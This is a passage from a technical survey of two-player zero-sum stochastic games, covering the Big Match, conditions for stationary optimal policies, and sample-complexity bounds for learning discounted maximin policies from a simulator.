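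No opponent can push it lower. To see why, count the match as worth ½ while it lasts, 1 once won and 0 once lost. The claim is that Player 1's expected worth never falls below M/(2(M+1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9. After one Left, Player 1 is in the position of someone starting afresh with M = 8, where the bound is 4/9. After one Right, it is as if M were 10, where the bound is 5/11. The expected worth is then at least

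after Left: 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 4/9 = 0.45  after Right: 0.99 · 5/11 = 0.45.

The square in the formula makes the two sides balance in this way for every M, so the bound carries over from one step to the next. The actual rewards can fall short of this imaginary worth by at most M/2 in total, because while the match lasts Player 2 has played Left at most M more times than Right. Player 1's average over T steps is therefore at least M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2T), which is 0.4455 for M = 9 and T = 1,000.

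When γ is near 1, the optimal discounted policy stops with probability close to 1−γ. A stopping probability of 1/100 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99, so Blackwell and Ferguson's player behaves like a discounted player who becomes more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones. In 1981, Mertens and Neyman used this idea to prove that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has an average value from each starting state, equal to the limit of the rescaled discounted values as γ approaches 1. For every ε, each player has a single policy that comes within ε of the value in every sufficiently long finite game and in the infinite game.

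Bewley and Kohlberg had already proved in 1976 that the discounted and finite-horizon values converge to a common limit. Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral (2018) explain in *Definable Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* that the later theorem added that players can play nearly optimally without knowing the horizon, provided that it is long enough.

In Mertens and Neyman's construction, Player 1 keeps a running score. After every step, Player 1 adds the reward just received, subtracts the rescaled discounted value of the new state and adds a small bonus proportional to ε. The score may never drop below its initial level. At each step Player 1 plays the optimal mixture of the discounted game for the current γ, which is closer to 1 when the score is higher. Because the score has a floor, the total reward is at least the sum of the values of the states visited, apart from the small bonuses and a limited number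 of corrections at the floor. The discount factor also changes so slowly that the expected value of the current state never falls much below the value at the start. The average reward therefore stays close to the value.

Such a policy doesn't fit in a table with one row per state, and a few extra rows for remembering the past wouldn't be enough. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) proves that if Player 1 has a finite number of memory states in the Big Match and Player 2 can see which one is in use, Player 2 can again push the average below any ε. Player 1 can do well in the Big Match with finitely many memory states if they stay hidden, but whether that holds in every stochastic game is an open question. With visible memory, earlier constructions needed a number of memory states proportional to the number of steps. The paper's construction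 updates the score only occasionally and at random, so the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Conditions that restore stationary policies

The Big Match has no stationary optimal policy because it contains an irreversible step. If Player 1 can always recover from a bad state, stationary optimal policies exist. Wei and colleagues use three such conditions. Two are the strict and milder versions of the diameter, and the third, called the mirror condition here, swaps the players' roles in the milder version.

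| Condition | Requirement for every pair of states | Eleven-state game | Big Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Every pair of stationary policies makes the trip within D expected steps | Fails | Fails |
| Milder | Whatever stationary policy Player 2 uses, Player 1 has one that makes the trip within D expected steps | Holds with D = 10 | Fails |
| Mirror | Whatever stationary policy Player 1 uses, Player 2 has one that makes the trip within D expected steps | Fails | Fails |

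The strict condition implies the other two.

Wei and colleagues motivate the milder condition with a game in which Player 2 can lock Player 1 into a bad state. Suppose Player 1 had one more action at the start of the eleven-state game, leading to a cell with no reward. In the cell, column 1 keeps Player 1 inside and column 2 returns them to the start. The best policy is never to enter, but a learner can't know that before trying the action. If they try it once against an opponent who always plays column 1, they lose 0.6 a step forever, so their regret grows in proportion to the length of play.

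A stationary maximin policy still exists despite the cell, since avoiding the cell and tossing the coin in the good state guarantees 0.6 from the start. But the cell makes the value depend on the starting state, because a player who begins there can guarantee only 0. It also makes learning by trial and error dangerous. The Big Match has the further problem that no stationary policy comes near the value.

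To test for such traps, we need to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. We choose a target state and list all the others. We then repeatedly cross out any state in which, whichever action Player 2 chooses, Player 1 has an action that might lead to the target or to a state already crossed out. If any states remain when no more can be crossed out, Player 2 can keep play among them forever, away from the target. The milder condition holds for some finite D exactly when no states remain, whichever target we choose, though the size of D depends on the probabilities. Observed transitions alone can't confirm a trap, because a transition that has never occurred may just be rare.

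The proof that the milder condition is sufficient, which Wei and colleagues assemble from older results by Hordijk and Federgruen, goes through the discounted game. Let V(s) be the plain discounted value of state s, and let Player 2 use an optimal stationary policy for that γ. From s, Player 1 could first travel to another state s′ and play optimally from there. The trip takes at most D steps on average and its rewards are at least 0, so the only loss comes from the delay:

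V(s) ≥ γ^D · V(s′) ≥ V(s′) − D(1−γ)V(s′) ≥ V(s′) − D.

The last step holds because V(s′) is at most 1/(1−γ). The discounted values of any two states therefore differ by at most D, however close γ is to 1. In the eleven-state game, the largest difference is 4.8 at γ = 0.95 and 5.7 at γ = 0.99, and approaches the span of 6 as γ tends to 1.

As γ approaches 1, the values grow without bound, but their differences stay between −D and D, and the rescaled value and the probabilities in the optimal policies stay between 0 and 1. We can therefore choose a sequence of discount factors approaching 1 along which all the bounded quantities converge. In the limit, the differences become the bias h, the rescaled value becomes ρ, and Shapley's equation becomes the average-reward optimality equation. The limiting policies are optimal for both players, and ρ is the same from every starting state.

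In the Big Match, this argument fails at the first step. The won state has discounted value 1/(1−γ) and the lost state has value 0, so the difference is unbounded as γ → 1. Player 1's discounted maximin policies converge to the policy of never stopping, which guarantees an average reward of only 0.

The eleven-state game meets the milder condition but fails the strict one, as its two diameters showed. It also fails the mirror condition, because Player 2 has no influence on the transitions and cannot make Player 1 leave the start. The mirror condition also fails when Player 1 follows the maximin policy, because Player 1 then tosses the coin in the good state forever and Player 2 cannot bring play back to the start.

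To get a sample bound when the learner controls both players, Wei and colleagues assume the mirror condition as well as the milder one. Their algorithm fixes Player 1's current policy and solves a one-player problem to find Player 2's most damaging response. The mirror condition lets Player 2 move between states in that problem, so the state values have a span of at most D, just as the milder condition limits the span for Player 1. The existence of a stationary maximin policy does not depend on the mirror condition. The eleven-state game has such a policy, but this bound does not cover it.

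A modeler can force all three conditions to hold by adding random restarts. If each step of the eleven-state game has a 1% chance of moving play to a uniformly random state, the expected time to reach any given state is at most 1,100 steps, whatever policies the players use. But this D is 110 times as large as before, and the restarts also change the game's value, which falls from 0.6 to about 0.571 because they often send Player 1 back along the road.

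None of the conditions is necessary. In a version of the Big Match where the won and lost states each return play to the match with probability 1% per step, Player 2 can still keep Player 1 out of the won state by always playing Right, so the milder condition fails. Yet a stationary policy that stops with probability 1/102 guarantees an average reward of ½ from every starting state. Player 1 loses only about 100 steps of reward after a lost match, and the bias has a span of 100. As the chance of return shrinks toward 0, the game approaches the original Big Match, the span grows without limit, and the stopping probability tends to 0.

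Wei and colleagues leave open the case of a much weaker condition, that the two players can reach every state within D expected steps if they cooperate. The cell meets this condition, since Player 2 can choose column 2. A learner facing a hostile opponent can still suffer regret that grows linearly with time, but a learner who controls both players can always get out, and might be able to learn from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the game.

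### Turn-based games

Turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice in each state, need no connectivity condition. With average reward, such a game has a value from every starting state, though the value may differ between states. Each player has a pure stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, even against an opponent who uses the full history. *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to Liggett and Lippman.

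This is because turn-based discounted games have pure stationary optimal policies, and there are only finitely many of these. Some pair of them must therefore be optimal for a sequence of values of γ approaching 1, and that pair is also optimal for the average reward. In the Big Match, by contrast, Player 1's optimal probability of stopping changes whenever γ does, so no policy is optimal for more than one value of γ.

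Making the Big Match turn-based removes the difficulty. If Player 2 moves first, Player 1 stops after Left and continues after Right, and wins 1 every round. If Player 1 moves first, Player 2 answers Stop with Right and Continue with Left, and Player 1 gets 0 every round. Either way, both players have pure stationary optimal policies, even though they still cannot leave the won and lost states.

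## Why discounted sample bounds grow so fast as the discount factor nears one

In the eleven-state game, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the discounted maximin policy right for the long run too. But a γ close to 1 is expensive. With a simulator, the number of queries needed for each triple of a state and a joint action is, up to a constant and a logarithm,

N ≈ 1/((1−γ)³ε²),

where ε is the error allowed in the total discounted reward. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies this number by 1,000, and going on to 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000 again. The ε² is the usual cost of averaging, since halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. The cube takes longer to explain.

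### One-step errors and the fourth power

If each player follows a fixed stationary policy, play from state s produces a total discounted reward V(s). In the estimated game, the same policies produce a slightly different total. At each step, the expected value of the next state is PV in the true game and P̂V in the estimated one, and the difference is the one-step error. The gap between the totals is the discounted sum of these errors along the path. Since the weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1−γ), the gap is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error.

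P̂V is the average of N independent draws of V(s′), each between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average can stray, using only the range of the draws. Zhang and colleagues apply it to all SAB triples at once and find that, with probability at least 1−δ, no one-step error exceeds

(1/(1−γ)) · √(2 log(2SAB/δ)/N).

Multiplying by γ/(1−γ) gives a total error of order 1/((1−γ)²√N). One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the size of the values and the other from the number of steps over which the mistake is repeated. To reduce the total error to ε, √N has to be of order 1/((1−γ)²ε), so N has to be of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

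The same bound holds for the value of the game, even though the players choose new policies in the estimated game. When the entries of a matrix game change, its value changes by at most the largest change in any entry. The gap between the true and estimated values is therefore at most γ times the one-step error plus γ times the gap itself. Solving for the gap bounds it by γ/(1−γ) times the one-step error.

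None of this requires accurate estimates of the transition probabilities. With 1,000 possible next states and 100 queries, most next states never appear, yet the average of V(s′) over the samples may already be close to its expected value. Chen and colleagues likewise note that evaluating a fixed policy can take S times fewer samples than learning the transition probabilities.

The fourth power is too pessimistic, especially in the eleven-state game. Every transition in that game is deterministic, so one query per triple, or 66 in all, reproduces the game exactly. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 billion queries per triple, because it uses the range of V and ignores how much V(s′) varies between draws.

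### Why the variances cannot all be large

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance of V(s′) into account. If that variance is v, the average of N draws is off by about √(v/N), plus a less important term that shrinks like 1/N. The total error then depends on how large the standard deviations √v can be along a path.

At γ = 0.99 the values lie between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation at a single step can be as large as 50. If it were 50 at every step, the total discounted reward would have a standard deviation of about 350. But the total also lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation is at most 50, and the variance therefore cannot be large at every step.

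To make this exact, let W be the variance of the total discounted reward from a given state and joint action. Zhang and colleagues use the identity

W = γ²v + γ²PW,

where PW is the expected variance from the next state and joint action. The first term is the uncertainty that the next transition resolves, and the second is the uncertainty still left after it. The identity is exact if both policies are pure. If the players randomize, their choice of actions adds some variance of its own and W is at least the right-hand side, which is the direction the argument needs. Applying the identity again and again gives

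γ²v₀ + γ⁴E[v₁] + γ⁶E[v₂] + … ≤ W ≤ 1/(1−γ)²,

where v_t is the variance of the next state's value at step t. If every v could be at its largest, 1/(4(1−γ)²), at the same time, the sum would be of order 1/(1−γ)³.

The total variance along a path is therefore limited, and a single transition can account for all of it. At γ = 0.99, a fair coin toss between the won and lost states of the Big Match has a standard deviation of 50, but later steps add no variance because the outcome is already settled. If the variance is the same at every step, the standard deviation per step can be at most about 7.

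One-step errors add up as standard deviations, not as variances, so the worst case spreads the budget evenly over the effective horizon. Zhang and colleagues show that the discounted sum of the √v is at most

√(2/(1−γ)³).

At γ = 0.99, the bound √(2/(1−γ)³) on the discounted sum of standard deviations is 1,414, whereas a standard deviation of 50 at every step would give a sum of 5,000. Dividing the bound by √N and setting the result equal to ε gives N of order 2/((1−γ)³ε²), which at this γ is one-fiftieth of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Chen and colleagues derive the same rate algebraically by substituting V = r + γPV into the formula for the variance, which makes the squares of V largely cancel along the path.

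In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) proved the cubic rate for estimating the optimal values of a one-player problem. They also observed that most algorithms with guarantees for learning by exploration still relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which made their bounds looser than necessary.

When the game has a finite horizon of T steps, the bound also grows with the cube of the horizon. For a one-player problem, Chen and colleagues give T³/ε² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, for each state, action and step. They let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, so there are T tables to estimate and the total number of queries grows like T⁴.

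### A state that pays until it stops

No cleverer method can avoid the cube in the worst case, and two states are enough to show why. The first pays 1 at every step, and play stays there with probability p. Otherwise play moves to a dead state, which has no reward and no exit. Nobody has a choice to make, and the learner only has to find the value of the paying state. This satisfies V = 1 + γpV, so

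V = 1/(1−γp).

If γ and p are both 0.99, V is 50.25. For V to be higher by 1, the chance of leaving, 1 − p, has to fall from 1% to 0.961%. In N queries, the learner sees about 0.01N departures at the higher chance and 0.0096N at the lower, but random variation in the count is about √(0.01N). The difference exceeds this variation only once N reaches about 64,000. The learner needs about 80 queries if γ and p are both 0.9, and 63 million if both are 0.999.

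In general, V changes with p at the rate γ/(1−γp)². When p equals γ and both are close to 1, this is about 1/(4(1−γ)²), so a change of ε in value corresponds to a change of only about 4(1−γ)²ε in p. The observed frequency of staying has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N), or about √((1−γ)/N). The two are equal when

N ≈ (1−γ)/(16(1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/(16(1−γ)³ε²).

The numerator 1−γ reduces the fourth power to a cube. It arises because departures are rare, so their observed frequency varies less than the frequency of heads in fair coin flips. The variance in the example is also close to its upper limit. At γ = 0.99, the next state is worth either 50.25 or 0, which gives a standard deviation of 5, compared with a limit of about 7.

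The problem is hard when the probability p of staying in the paying state is near γ. If play leaves much sooner, the state's value is small, so any error in estimating it is small too. If play almost never leaves, a few queries are enough to estimate how often it does. Chen and colleagues set the probability of leaving at (1−γ)/(3γ). Maximizing the required number of queries N over p shows that this is essentially the hardest choice when γ is near 1, and it requires about 1.7 times as many queries as p = γ.

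The proof compares two versions of the example whose values differ by more than 2ε, so an estimator accurate to within ε in both versions could tell them apart. But each query provides only a little evidence about which version is the true one. With at most 0.003/((1−γ)³ε²) queries per state, every estimator is off by more than ε with probability above 10% in at least one version.

Chen and colleagues build a larger problem by repeating the example across S−1 paying states, each with A actions. Each state has a default action, and the versions of the problem differ in which state has a better action and which action it is. The learner can't rule out any of the (S−1)(A−1) candidate state-action pairs without testing it, so the total number of samples is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²).

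### Carrying the lower bound over to games

Zhang and colleagues turn the hard one-player problem into a game by adding a Player 2 whose actions have no effect. An ε-maximin policy for Player 1 in this game is an ε-optimal policy in the original problem, so the one-player lower bound of about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples also applies to games.

If the goal is an ε-Nash pair, giving the dummy actions to Player 1 instead replaces A with B in the bound. The larger of A and B is at least half their sum, which is why Zhang and colleagues state the bound with S(A+B). If Player 1 only needs a maximin policy, giving Player 1 the dummy actions yields no bound, because every policy is then maximin. But the number of samples still depends on B if Player 1 has to decide whether to enter a room where one of Player 2's B actions may be harmful, because Player 1 can't know whether to enter without testing all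 of them.

The plug-in method samples all SAB triples, which is more than S(A+B). With S = 20 and A = B = 5, SAB is 500 and S(A+B) is 200. The one-player proof does not easily extend to a bound with AB, because it relies on hiding a single good action, and changing one entry of a matrix game barely affects the game's value. If both players mix evenly over five actions, they hit any given entry once in 25 plays on average, so a small change of d in that entry shifts the value by about d/25. Zhang and colleagues do prove a lower bound with SAB when the learner has to collect all the data before seeing the rewards, because the rewards can then make any entry important.

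### The one-player rate, settled up to constants

The variance argument assumed fixed policies, but a learner computes a policy from the data, so the policy's estimated value and the sampling errors are not independent. For one-player problems, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, dealt with this without losing anything but a constant. They analyze the plug-in method with n queries for each pair of a state and an action. With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting policy is within

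37 · √(log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³n))

of optimal from every state. The guarantee covers, all at once, every policy that is within 1/((1−γ)n) of optimal in the estimated problem, so it doesn't matter which solver the learner uses. It also holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible total, beyond which any policy would do.

Bernstein's inequality applies to values fixed independently of the samples, but the estimated optimal values V̂ depend partly on the samples drawn at any given state s and action a. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues got around this by making s absorbing, giving it an arbitrary value u, and solving the rest of the estimated problem. The resulting values, V(u), don't depend on the samples at s. They equal V̂ for one particular u, but finding that u requires the samples, so Agarwal and colleagues apply the inequality to a grid of possible u. The inequality could fail at any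 grid point, so a finer grid means more chances of failure, which adds a factor of 1/(1−γ) inside the logarithm.

Zurek and Chen need only two values of u. They define

φ(u) = (u − r)/γ − PV(u),

which measures how far u is from satisfying the value equation for action a at s, and a second function φ̂ with P̂ in place of P. Both increase with u, because V(u) never rises faster than u itself. If the estimated optimal policy uses action a, the u that gives V̂ is the point where φ̂ is zero. At that point, φ equals the one-step error (P̂−P)V̂, the quantity to be bounded. It is then enough to find one u below that point and one above it without looking at the samples at (s, a), since φ at the unknown point must lie between its values at those two. If the estimated optimal policy doesn't use action a, one can delete the action without changing V̂, which therefore doesn't depend on those samples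 in the first place.

This improves only the logarithmic factor, but the difference can be substantial. An earlier analysis by the same two researchers covered the same range of ε, but its bound had the cube of log(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) in place of log(SA/δ). With 20 states, five actions, γ = 0.999, ε = 50 and δ = 0.05, the cube is about 1,190 and log(SA/δ) is 7.6. Removing γ from the logarithm also matters for their average-reward theorems, in which γ approaches 1 as the data grow.

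Their lower bound has the same form, including the factor log(SA/δ). It uses states that give reward, like those above, but with one unknown action that is slightly more persistent than the others. The logarithm appears because, among many ordinary actions, some will look good by luck, so the learner needs more evidence about each. The bound also covers learners that return randomized policies, which is useful for games because a learned maximin policy will usually be randomized. The version by Chen and colleagues covers only deterministic policies.

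Zurek and Chen assume that the learner fixes the number of queries for each pair in advance. An adaptive learner could stop testing actions that already look bad. The best lower bound they list for adaptive learners has the same cubic factor, but its logarithmic factor is only log(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 0.05.

They wrote a new proof because they found gaps in the 2013 proof by Azar, Munos and Kappen, which claimed the factor log(SA/δ) for adaptive learners too. The 2013 proof considers only estimators that use a state-action pair's own samples to estimate its value. But in its examples, one unknown parameter affects the values of several pairs, so samples from one pair also give information about others. The proof also treats errors at different pairs as independent once the number of samples from each is given. An adaptive learner decides how many samples to take after seeing earlier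 results, so the errors can be dependent even when these numbers are given. The cubic rate still holds because other proofs establish it.

The rate omits constants and logarithms, so it shows how the sample requirement grows with γ and ε but is a poor guide to how many samples to collect. For 20 states, five actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the rate gives 100 million samples, while Zurek and Chen's upper bound is 1.4 trillion and their lower bound is about 7,900.

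### Total error and error per step

An error of 1 in the total discounted reward is a tenth of its range at γ = 0.9 but a thousandth at γ = 0.999. If ε stays at 1 while γ grows, the learner must therefore solve a problem with a longer horizon to a higher relative precision.

A per-step error of e, on the scale of a single reward, is a total error of e/(1−γ), and substituting this for ε gives

N ≈ 1/((1−γ)e²).

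Two of the three factors disappear. The following table applies both formulas, without constants and logarithms, to a game with S = 20 and A = B = 5, which has 500 triples.

| γ | Samples for a total error of 1 | The same error per step | Samples for an error of 0.05 per step | The same error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 × 10⁵ | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁷ | 5 |
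| 0.999 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁸ | 50 |

At γ = 0.9, achieving an error of 0.05 per step takes four times as many samples as achieving a total error of 1. The two requirements are equivalent at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.999, achieving a total error of 1 takes 2,500 times as many samples as achieving an error of 0.05 per step.

The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from how rarely play leaves the paying state, not from the choice of units. With p = γ, the reward per step in that state is about ½ and depends on how often play leaves. To estimate this rate well enough for a per-step error of 0.05, the learner has to see about 25 departures, whatever γ is. A departure happens on average once in 1/(1−γ) queries, so 25 departures take about 250 queries at γ = 0.9 and 25,000 at γ = 0.999. For a total error of 1, the number of departures needed also grows, from about 600 at γ = 0.99 to about 60,000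 at γ = 0.999.

The appropriate measure depends on why the rewards are discounted. If γ reflects an interest rate and the rewards are sums of money, the total is the present value of the game, and an error of 1 means the same amount of money at every γ. If discounting is only used to approximate a long run without discounting, the error per step is the appropriate measure.

A small error per step can add up to a large total error, and for a long time the theorems did not cover such errors. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.05 per step adds up to 50. The 2013 upper bound for learning a policy by the plug-in method applies only to total errors up to 1/√((1−γ)S), which is about 7 with 20 states. Agarwal and colleagues raised the limit to 1/√(1−γ), or about 32, which is still below 50. Chen and colleagues credit the first result for the full range of errors to work published in 2020, which added small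 random perturbations to the rewards. Zurek and Chen's theorem covers total errors up to 1,000 at this γ without perturbing the rewards.

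## Learning a discounted maximin policy from a simulator

The cubic rate 1/((1−γ)³ε²) carries over from one player to two, but the second player adds two difficulties. Player 2 can exploit errors in the estimated game that would be harmless in a one-player problem. Each state also has AB joint actions, which can far exceed the A + B actions the players have separately.

### The plug-in method and its bound

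In the plug-in method of Zhang and colleagues, the learner queries the simulator N times at every triple (s, a, b), estimates the game from the counts, and solves the estimated game, for example by applying Shapley's operator until the values converge. Player 1's stationary policy in that solution is the learned maximin policy.

Up to a logarithm, N of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²) is enough to estimate the value of the game to within ε from every state. The total is therefore of order

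SAB/((1−γ)³ε²).

The solver may stop before it reaches an exact solution, but its error grows in the final result. If its policies are off by e in the estimated game, the error in the estimated value can rise by 9γe/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a solver error of 0.001 can add about 0.9. Reducing the solver error takes more computation but no more samples.

The theorem covers ε only up to 1/√(1−γ), the same limit that Agarwal and colleagues had for one player. At γ = 0.999, a learner who would accept a total error of 50 has to aim for about 32, which takes 2.5 times as many samples.

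### Why a good value estimate can come with a bad policy

Suppose Player 1 can choose between a safe row, worth 50 against either column, and a risky row, worth 50 against column 1. Against column 2, the risky row leads to an outcome worth 50 with probability 0.9 and to a dead state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 45 on average. With N = 20, there is a 12% chance that no query returns the dead state. In that case, the risky row is also worth 50 against either column in the estimated game. The estimated game then has the same value as the true game, 50, but the solver may return the risky row, which guarantees only 45 in the true game because Player 2 can respond with column 2.

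More accurate estimates limit this loss. If every entry of a matrix is within ε of the truth, a mixture that is optimal for the estimated matrix is within 2ε of optimal for the true one. Player 1 plays such a mixture at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, entries accurate to within 1 give a bound of 200, which is useless because the largest possible total is 100. By this argument, guaranteeing a policy error of 1 requires entries accurate to within 0.005, which takes 40,000 times as many samples. The argument applies to any solver, but it raises the rate to SAB/((1−γ)⁵ε²), where ε is now the policy error.

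To recover the cubic rate, Zhang and colleagues compare what each policy guarantees in the two games. The true maximin policy guarantees nearly as much in the estimated game as in the true one. In the estimated game, the learned policy guarantees at least as much as the true maximin policy, up to the solver's error. They then have to bound how far the learned policy's guarantee can fall when Player 2 switches to the best response in the true game.

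This last step is difficult because the learned policy depends on the samples. In the one-player proof, Agarwal and colleagues dealt with such dependence by trying a grid of values u for an absorbing state. A small change in u changes the values of the other states only slightly, so a nearby grid point is good enough, but the same small change can change the policy completely. For example, if row 1 is worth 50.0001 and row 2 is worth 50, a tiny change can move Player 1 from always playing row 1 to always playing row 2, and Player 2's best response may change too.

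Zhang and colleagues therefore require a smooth planning oracle, a solver whose action probabilities change by at most C times the change in the estimated values. The sample bound depends on C only through a logarithm, so C can be very large. With such a solver, Player 1's policy is within ε + 4e/(1−γ) of maximin at the cubic rate, where e is again the solver's error. They leave open whether the same guarantee holds for an arbitrary solver.

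They propose two smooth solvers. One averages over all possible mixtures, giving more weight to those with higher guarantees. The other first solves the estimated game and then, in each state, solves a matrix game with a small bonus for randomizing. Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-Based Stochastic Game*, object that the oracle is computationally intractable. That is a reasonable objection to the first solver, but the second needs only one extra matrix game per state, with a unique solution that standard methods find efficiently. The bonus must be tiny, though. If it is τ times the entropy of the mixture, with five actions per player, γ = 0.99 and an allowed solver error of 1, τ has to be about 0.000008.

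### Rewards known before or after sampling

The plug-in rate matches the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for rewards revealed only after sampling, which scales with SAB. It does not match the lower bound for rewards known from the start, which scales with S(A + B).

In their hard example for rewards revealed after sampling, each joint action leads to its own rewarding state, and the learner has to find out how long the game stays in each of these states. The following matrix has the same structure with simpler numbers. The unknown entry x is either 50 or 46.

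| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 2 | 48 | 50 | x |
| Row 3 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

Row 1 guarantees Player 1 at least 49, and Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 49 with column 1, so x does not affect the value. Now suppose the learner finds out, after sampling, that the states that determine the entries for rows 1 and 3 in column 3 have lower rewards, so both entries fall to 42. If x is 46, Player 1 should always play row 2, and the value is 46. If x is 50, Player 1 should play row 1 with probability 2/9 and row 2 with probability 7/9, and the value is about 48.2, so increasing x by 4 now raises the value by about 2.2.

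With different rewards, almost any other entry could have been decisive in the same way. So a learner who doesn't know the rewards in advance has to measure every entry equally accurately.

A learner who knows the rewards can estimate the first matrix roughly and then stop sampling x. The plug-in method cannot do this, because it fixes the same N for every triple before it starts. For matrix games, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Fearnley and Savani that about k log k/ε² single-entry queries are enough to find an ε-Nash pair in a k-by-k game. For a fixed ε and a large k, this is far fewer than the k² entries. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that A + B is the right dependence when the rewards are known, and that another kind of method may achieve it.

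Uniform sampling has an advantage if the rewards may still change. The learner can use the same data for M different reward functions, which only adds log M to the logarithm in the bound. With 20 states, five actions per player, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, estimating the value for 1,000 reward functions takes about 40% more samples than for one, ignoring constants.

### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, only one player moves in each state, so with A actions per state the learner has to sample only SA state-action pairs, not joint actions. Pure policies are also enough. Two quite different methods reach the rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors because one-player problems are a special case and their lower bound applies here too.

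*Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* (Sidford, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a form of Q-learning, which updates estimates of the value of each action without storing transition probabilities. For Player 1, the method maintains a policy and a list of state values. The list starts at 0 in every state, never decreases and, with high probability, never exceeds the true values. The policy must ensure that in every state, whatever Player 2 does, the reward plus γ times the expected listed value of the next state is at least the listed value of the current state. By the cancelling argument used for Shapley's theorem, the policy then guarantees Player 1 at least the listed values. Once the list is within ε of the true values, the policy is therefore ε-maximin, so a good value estimate comes with an equally good policy. A second list, which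 starts at 1/(1−γ) and never increases, does the same for Player 2.

To keep the first list below the truth, the method subtracts an allowance for sampling error from each estimate. The updates are like rounds of Shapley's operator, and making progress takes on the order of 1/(1−γ) of them. Drawing a large new sample for each update would require too much data, so Sidford and colleagues use variance reduction. Suppose the current list is at most u below the true values. The method estimates the expected next value for this list once, from a large sample. In later updates it estimates only how much the expected next value has changed, which needs only a small sample because the change is at most u. After a batch of updates the error is at most u/2, and the method starts again from the improved list. At γ = 0.99, seven batches reduce the error from 100 to below 1.

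Each update also uses a small sample to estimate a change that can be as large as u, and the estimate must be accurate to about (1−γ)u. This takes about 1/(1−γ)² queries per pair, regardless of u. A batch has about 1/(1−γ) updates, so its small samples take about 1/(1−γ)³ queries per pair. Accepting an error above 1 therefore saves few queries, and the theorem covers only ε below 1.

Sidford and colleagues had to replace a proof step that works only with one player. With one player, the policy that looks best under the current estimates looks at least as good as the optimal policy, so the errors can be added up along the optimal policy's path, where the total variance is bounded. In states where Player 2 moves, the comparison reverses. They instead add up the errors along the path of an artificial pair of time-varying policies, and prove that the bound on total variance holds there too. *Improving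 Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in finite-horizon games with simultaneous moves, where the value estimates need not improve steadily. It uses variance reduction with the pair of upper and lower estimates with the smallest gap so far.

Cui and Yang show that the plug-in method also works in turn-based games, with any exact solver and for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). Their only change is to break ties by adding a small random amount between 0 and ξ to each reward before solving the estimated game. If the reward for action a in state s rises, the value of every other action in that state rises at most γ times as fast as the value of a. Two actions can therefore be nearly equal only for a narrow range of added amounts, and a random draw is unlikely to fall in that range. With high probability, the best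 action in every state is then better than the next best by a definite margin.

The margin serves the same purpose as the smooth oracle. If the grid of possible u is fine enough, the nearest grid point gives exactly the same pure policy as the true u. With 20 states, five actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, setting ξ = 0.00025 ensures that the random amounts add at most 0.1 to the total error. The grid then has about 26 trillion points, but the sample bound depends on the grid size only through its logarithm, which is about 31.

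If the original game has a margin of Δ between the best and second-best actions, about SA/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples are enough to recover the optimal policies exactly. Exact recovery is usually unrealistic with simultaneous moves, because the optimal probabilities shift slightly whenever the estimated entries do.

### How adaptive sampling reaches A + B

Player 1 can estimate a row's average payoff against Player 2's current mixture by playing the row against columns drawn at random from that mixture. Each play gives an unbiased sample of the average, regardless of the number of columns, so Player 1 doesn't need to know every entry in the row. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in Q-FTRL, a method for games with a finite horizon of T steps.

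The method works backwards from the last step, running K rounds at each step. In every round and every state, Player 1 tests each row once against a column drawn from Player 2's current mixture, and Player 2 tests each column once against a row drawn from Player 1's. A round therefore takes S(A + B) queries. Each result is the immediate reward plus the value already estimated for the next state. Each player keeps a running average of the results for each action, with more weight on recent rounds, and chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of its average. After K rounds, each player's policy for that step is a weighted average of the mixtures that player used.

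In the matrix game with entries 0.9 and 0.3, suppose Player 2 has so far played column 1 in 70% of the rounds. Row 1 has then averaged about 0.72 and row 2 about 0.48, so Player 1 moves towards row 1. Player 2 responds by moving towards column 2. The players' current mixtures may keep cycling, but their averages over the rounds approach 50-50.

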